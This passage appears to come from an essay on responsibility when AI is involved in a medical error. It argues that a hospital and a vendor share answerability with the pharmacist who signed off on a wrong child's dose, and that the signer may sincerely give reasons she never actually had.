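According to *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, observers judging responsibility may look beyond who signed to each party's authority and duties, what they could foresee and what chances they had to prevent the error. By those standards, the hospital and the vendor would have to answer alongside the pharmacist.

Making the signer answerable also doesn't ensure that she can give a good answer. The parents will want to know why she thought the dose was right for a four-year-old. If she never registered the child's age, she had no such reason. She might sincerely offer one anyway, as many pilots did after the false fire warning.
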